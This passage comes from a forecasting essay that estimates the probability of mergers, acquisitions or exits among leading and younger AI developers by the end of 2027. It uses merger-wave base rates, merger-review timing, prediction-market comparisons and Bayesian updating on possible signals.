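The chance of being in a merger wave is the hardest number to choose. Harford's 35 waves lasted two years each and cover 7% of the industry-years in the sample. Gärtner and Halbheer's estimates for Britain imply 17%. Money for AI is plentiful and purchases of smaller developers have become more common, so 20% seems reasonable. A figure near 0 or 100% would be overconfident, because even with two decades of hindsight Gärtner and Halbheer could not tell whether the United States was in a wave for much of the 1980s.

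The main calculation assumes a quiet rate of 2% a year, a wave rate of 20% a year and a 20% chance of being in a wave.

1. If the industry is quiet, the chance of a signed merger is 1 − e^(−0.02 × 1.08) = 2.1%.
2. If it is in a wave, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.2 × 1.08) = 19.5%.
3. The weighted average is 0.8 × 2.1% + 0.2 × 19.5% = 5.6%.

The next table varies the wave rate and the chance of being in a wave, and keeps the assumed quiet rate of 2%.

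| Assumed chance of being in a wave | Wave rate 9% (Harford's ratio) | Wave rate 20% (assumed) | Wave rate 38% (Baby Bells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 5.7% | 10.8% | 18% |

Doubling the quiet rate to 4% would raise the middle figure from 5.6% to 7.3%. The chance of being in a wave affects the result more than any other input, and it has the least evidence to support it.

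### Owners, reviewers and governments

The Bells and the railroads had ordinary shareholders who could accept a good offer, but at all five AI developers the founders or a foundation can in practice refuse one. Assuming this halves the chance of a deal lowers the estimate from 5.6% to 2.8%. Nobody has data on how often controlling founders refuse to merge, so the true reduction could be much larger.

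Merger review then removes most of the remaining probability. Serious American investigations take about 10 to 12 months on average, so a deal would usually have to be signed by early 2027 to get approval that year. The table splits signed deals into three groups, with an assumed share and time for each.

| What happens after signing | Assumed share of deals | Assumed time to approval | Share signed early enough | Contribution |
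|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval | 20% | 4 months | 9/13 | 14% |
| Long investigation | 50% | 11 months | 2/13 | 8% |
| Lawsuit, withdrawal or a longer review | 30% | After the deadline, or never | 0 | 0% |

About 22% of signed deals would have approval in time, which turns 2.8% into 0.6%.

A government-arranged merger needs its own term in the estimate, partly because the government could waive the merger review. An assumed 0.2% chance of such a merger over 13 months seems generous, since governments have less drastic options.

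| Step | Signed by the end of 2027 | Approved by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state model | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Owners can refuse (assumed to halve the chance) | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Time for merger review (assumed shares) | Not needed | 0.6% |
| Merger arranged by a government (assumed) | + 0.2% | + 0.2% |
| Forecast | 3% | 0.8% |

Repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest figures from the two-state table gives 1.5–9% for a signed deal and 0.5–2% for an approved one. These ranges cover only the choice of wave rate and the chance of being in a wave, so the real uncertainty is wider.

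### A smaller developer sells

Large companies and other developers absorbed six smaller model developers in the past three years. The Jeffreys estimate is 6.5/3, or about 2.2 deals a year, which gives an 87% chance of at least one more by the end of 2027. But four of the six were licence-and-hire deals, and counting only the two purchases or mergers of whole companies lowers the chance to 54%. If the forecast covers only whether companies sign a deal, it doesn't need to allow for merger review.

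A question about named companies is more informative than one about the whole field. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* covers six young developers: Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI, Discovery Loop, Ineffable Intelligence (founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver) and AMI Labs (founded by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist). S&P Global's list of start-ups implied that about 16% a year collapsed or were absorbed. Some of those failed, so it is reasonable to assume an average chance of 12% a year for a sale or a licence-and-hire deal.

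The rate should differ between the six companies. Reflection AI rents its computing under a lease that either side can end on 90 days' notice, and Nvidia has discussed buying it, so its assumed rate is 25% a year. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion for a staff of around 50, so its assumed rate is 7%. The assumed rate for each of the other four is 10%. The six rates add up to 0.72 a year, which gives a 54% chance of at least one deal by the end of 2027.

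This calculation treats the six companies as independent, although a fall in investors' confidence would hit all of them at once. Suppose a calm year, with an average rate of 4%, and a bad year, with an average rate of 20%, are equally likely. The average over both is still 12%, but the chance of at least one deal drops to 48%, because the deals would bunch together in the bad year. So the forecast for this list is about one half.

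### A developer stops training frontier models

None of the thirteen leading and following developers on the list has stopped training its own models. This is not evidence of a low exit rate, because the list includes only companies that are still competing. Inflection and Adept also trained large models, and both stopped competing after larger companies hired their leaders in 2024.

Shakeouts in older industries removed about 3–8% of firms a year. The following rates are assumptions within or near that range.

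| Developers | Assumed yearly chance that each one stops | Expected exits per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Cohere, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax | 8% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance | 2% | 0.06 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX | 1% | 0.05 |

Together they imply a 42% chance that at least one of the thirteen stops by the end of 2027. But a company can stop without announcing it, and a rule that requires twelve months without a new model would not count that exit until 2028. Assuming only half of the exits become public in time, the chance that the question resolves yes is about 24%.

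Among the five leaders alone, the assumed rates give a 5% chance of an exit, compared with 3% for a signed merger. A newcomer probably won't soon replace a leader that exits. FutureSearch's median date for Safe Superintelligence's first frontier model is April 2031, with a range from November 2027 to July 2039. That median is the earliest among the six young developers.

As with the model question, government-ordered stops should not count. According to 龙, Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department halt a lab's training when AI could cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

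### Comparing the forecast with market prices

Manifold's question on a merger between two of the five stood at 9% in December 2025, with 25 months left. If the monthly chance of a merger has stayed the same, that is equivalent to 4.8% with 13 months left, still six times the 0.8% forecast for an approved merger.

The wording of the Manifold question explains much of the gap. The market's creator may count a deal that is "substantially underway", so the market's probability should be compared with a figure between the forecasts for approved deals (0.8%) and signed deals (3%). The creator may also count a "merger in all but name", such as a very large licence-and-hire deal between two of the five. Adding an assumed 1% for this raises the upper figure to 4%. The remaining difference means little because the market has 12 traders and uses play money.

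A real-money market is not obviously better. In April 2026, with about eight months left, the price in Orrery's *Will OpenAI be acquired before 2027?* was 8 cents on the dollar, equivalent to more than 11% a year for a single company whose foundation can refuse to sell. A signed agreement with any buyer would count, so the question is much broader than one about the five developers. Only about $11,500 was available to trade against, so an informed trader could not have earned much by correcting the price.

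### Errors this method invites

- *Choosing cases after seeing the answer.* The Bells are a famous example of consolidation because they merged. Using their rate instead of Harford's ratio raises the middle row of the two-state table from 3.6% to 8.5%. Forecasters should write down their list of industries before looking up how many leaders merged.
- *Counting one cause twice.* The low merger rate among railroads since 2001 already reflects strict regulators. A forecaster who uses that rate and then makes a large deduction because regulators might block a deal has counted the same obstacle twice. The assumed 30% of deals that never win approval, or win it too late, partly does this.
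- *Treating three histories as a large sample.* Leading firms merged with each other on the railroads and in telecoms, but rarely among internet companies. Two cases out of three are consistent with a true frequency anywhere from 9% to 99%. Adding more detail about the same three industries does not narrow that range.
- *Ignoring mergers that never happened.* Histories of merger waves leave out most of the approaches that failed. Among the five AI developers there have been at least two since 2022, the OpenAI board's approach to Anthropic and the bid for OpenAI by Musk's group. That is an attempt every two years. With none successful, the Jeffreys prior for a proportion puts the chance of success at 0.5/3, or 17%. Together these figures give a 9% chance of a merger by the end of 2027, three times the forecast for a signed deal. Most of that 9% comes from the prior, but it is a reason not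 to treat 3% as precise.

### Updating when something changes

The forecast should fall as time passes, even without news. If nothing happens by mid-2027, about half the time will be gone, and the 3% forecast for a signed merger should fall to about 1.5%. In January 2025, a list of related questions beside Manifold's *Will NVIDIA and OpenAI announce intent to merge by end of 2025?* showed a 9% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would merge that year. By November the price was 1%. A constant monthly chance would have produced almost exactly that fall, so traders need not have learned anything about the two companies.

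When an indicator moves, the forecaster converts the probability into odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how often the signal appears before a merger, divided by how often it appears when no merger follows:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 3% probability of a merger is the same as odds of 0.031. Suppose OpenAI cancels its planned listing, and that this is three times as likely if a merger is coming as if one is not. The odds then triple to 0.093, which is a probability of 8.5%.

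Now suppose that share prices fall and borrowing costs rise in the same month, and that each signal also has an assumed ratio of 3. Multiplying by all three ratios gives odds of 0.84, or a probability of 46%. But one loss of confidence in AI could easily cause all three changes, and then the right answer is much closer to the 8.5% that one signal gives.

Confirmed talks between two of the five would be a much stronger signal. If talks become public before 60% of signed mergers, and in only 2% of cases where no merger follows, the ratio is 30, and the chance of a signed deal rises from 3% to 48%. An even chance is plausible because companies that admit they are negotiating can still fail to agree. In October Elon Musk called a merger of Tesla and SpaceX "a good idea", as Parekh noted in *‘The Fix Is In’ in AI* (2026). In December, SpaceX announced that the two companies had failed to agree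 on terms, as Inquisitr reported.

If the talks became public in June 2027 and led to a signature in July, only a deal that was approved quickly could finish by December. Assuming 20% of deals are approved that quickly, the chance of an approved merger would be about 10%, compared with 48% for a signed one.

A first merger should also change the forecast for a second. In the two-state model, a merger in any given month is ten times as likely in a wave as in quiet times, so the chance of being in a wave would rise from the assumed 20% to 71%, and the average yearly rate from 5.6% to 15%. The four remaining companies could pair up in six ways, compared with ten for the original five, which lowers the rate for a second merger to about 9% a year. That figure doesn't account for founders who refuse to merge.
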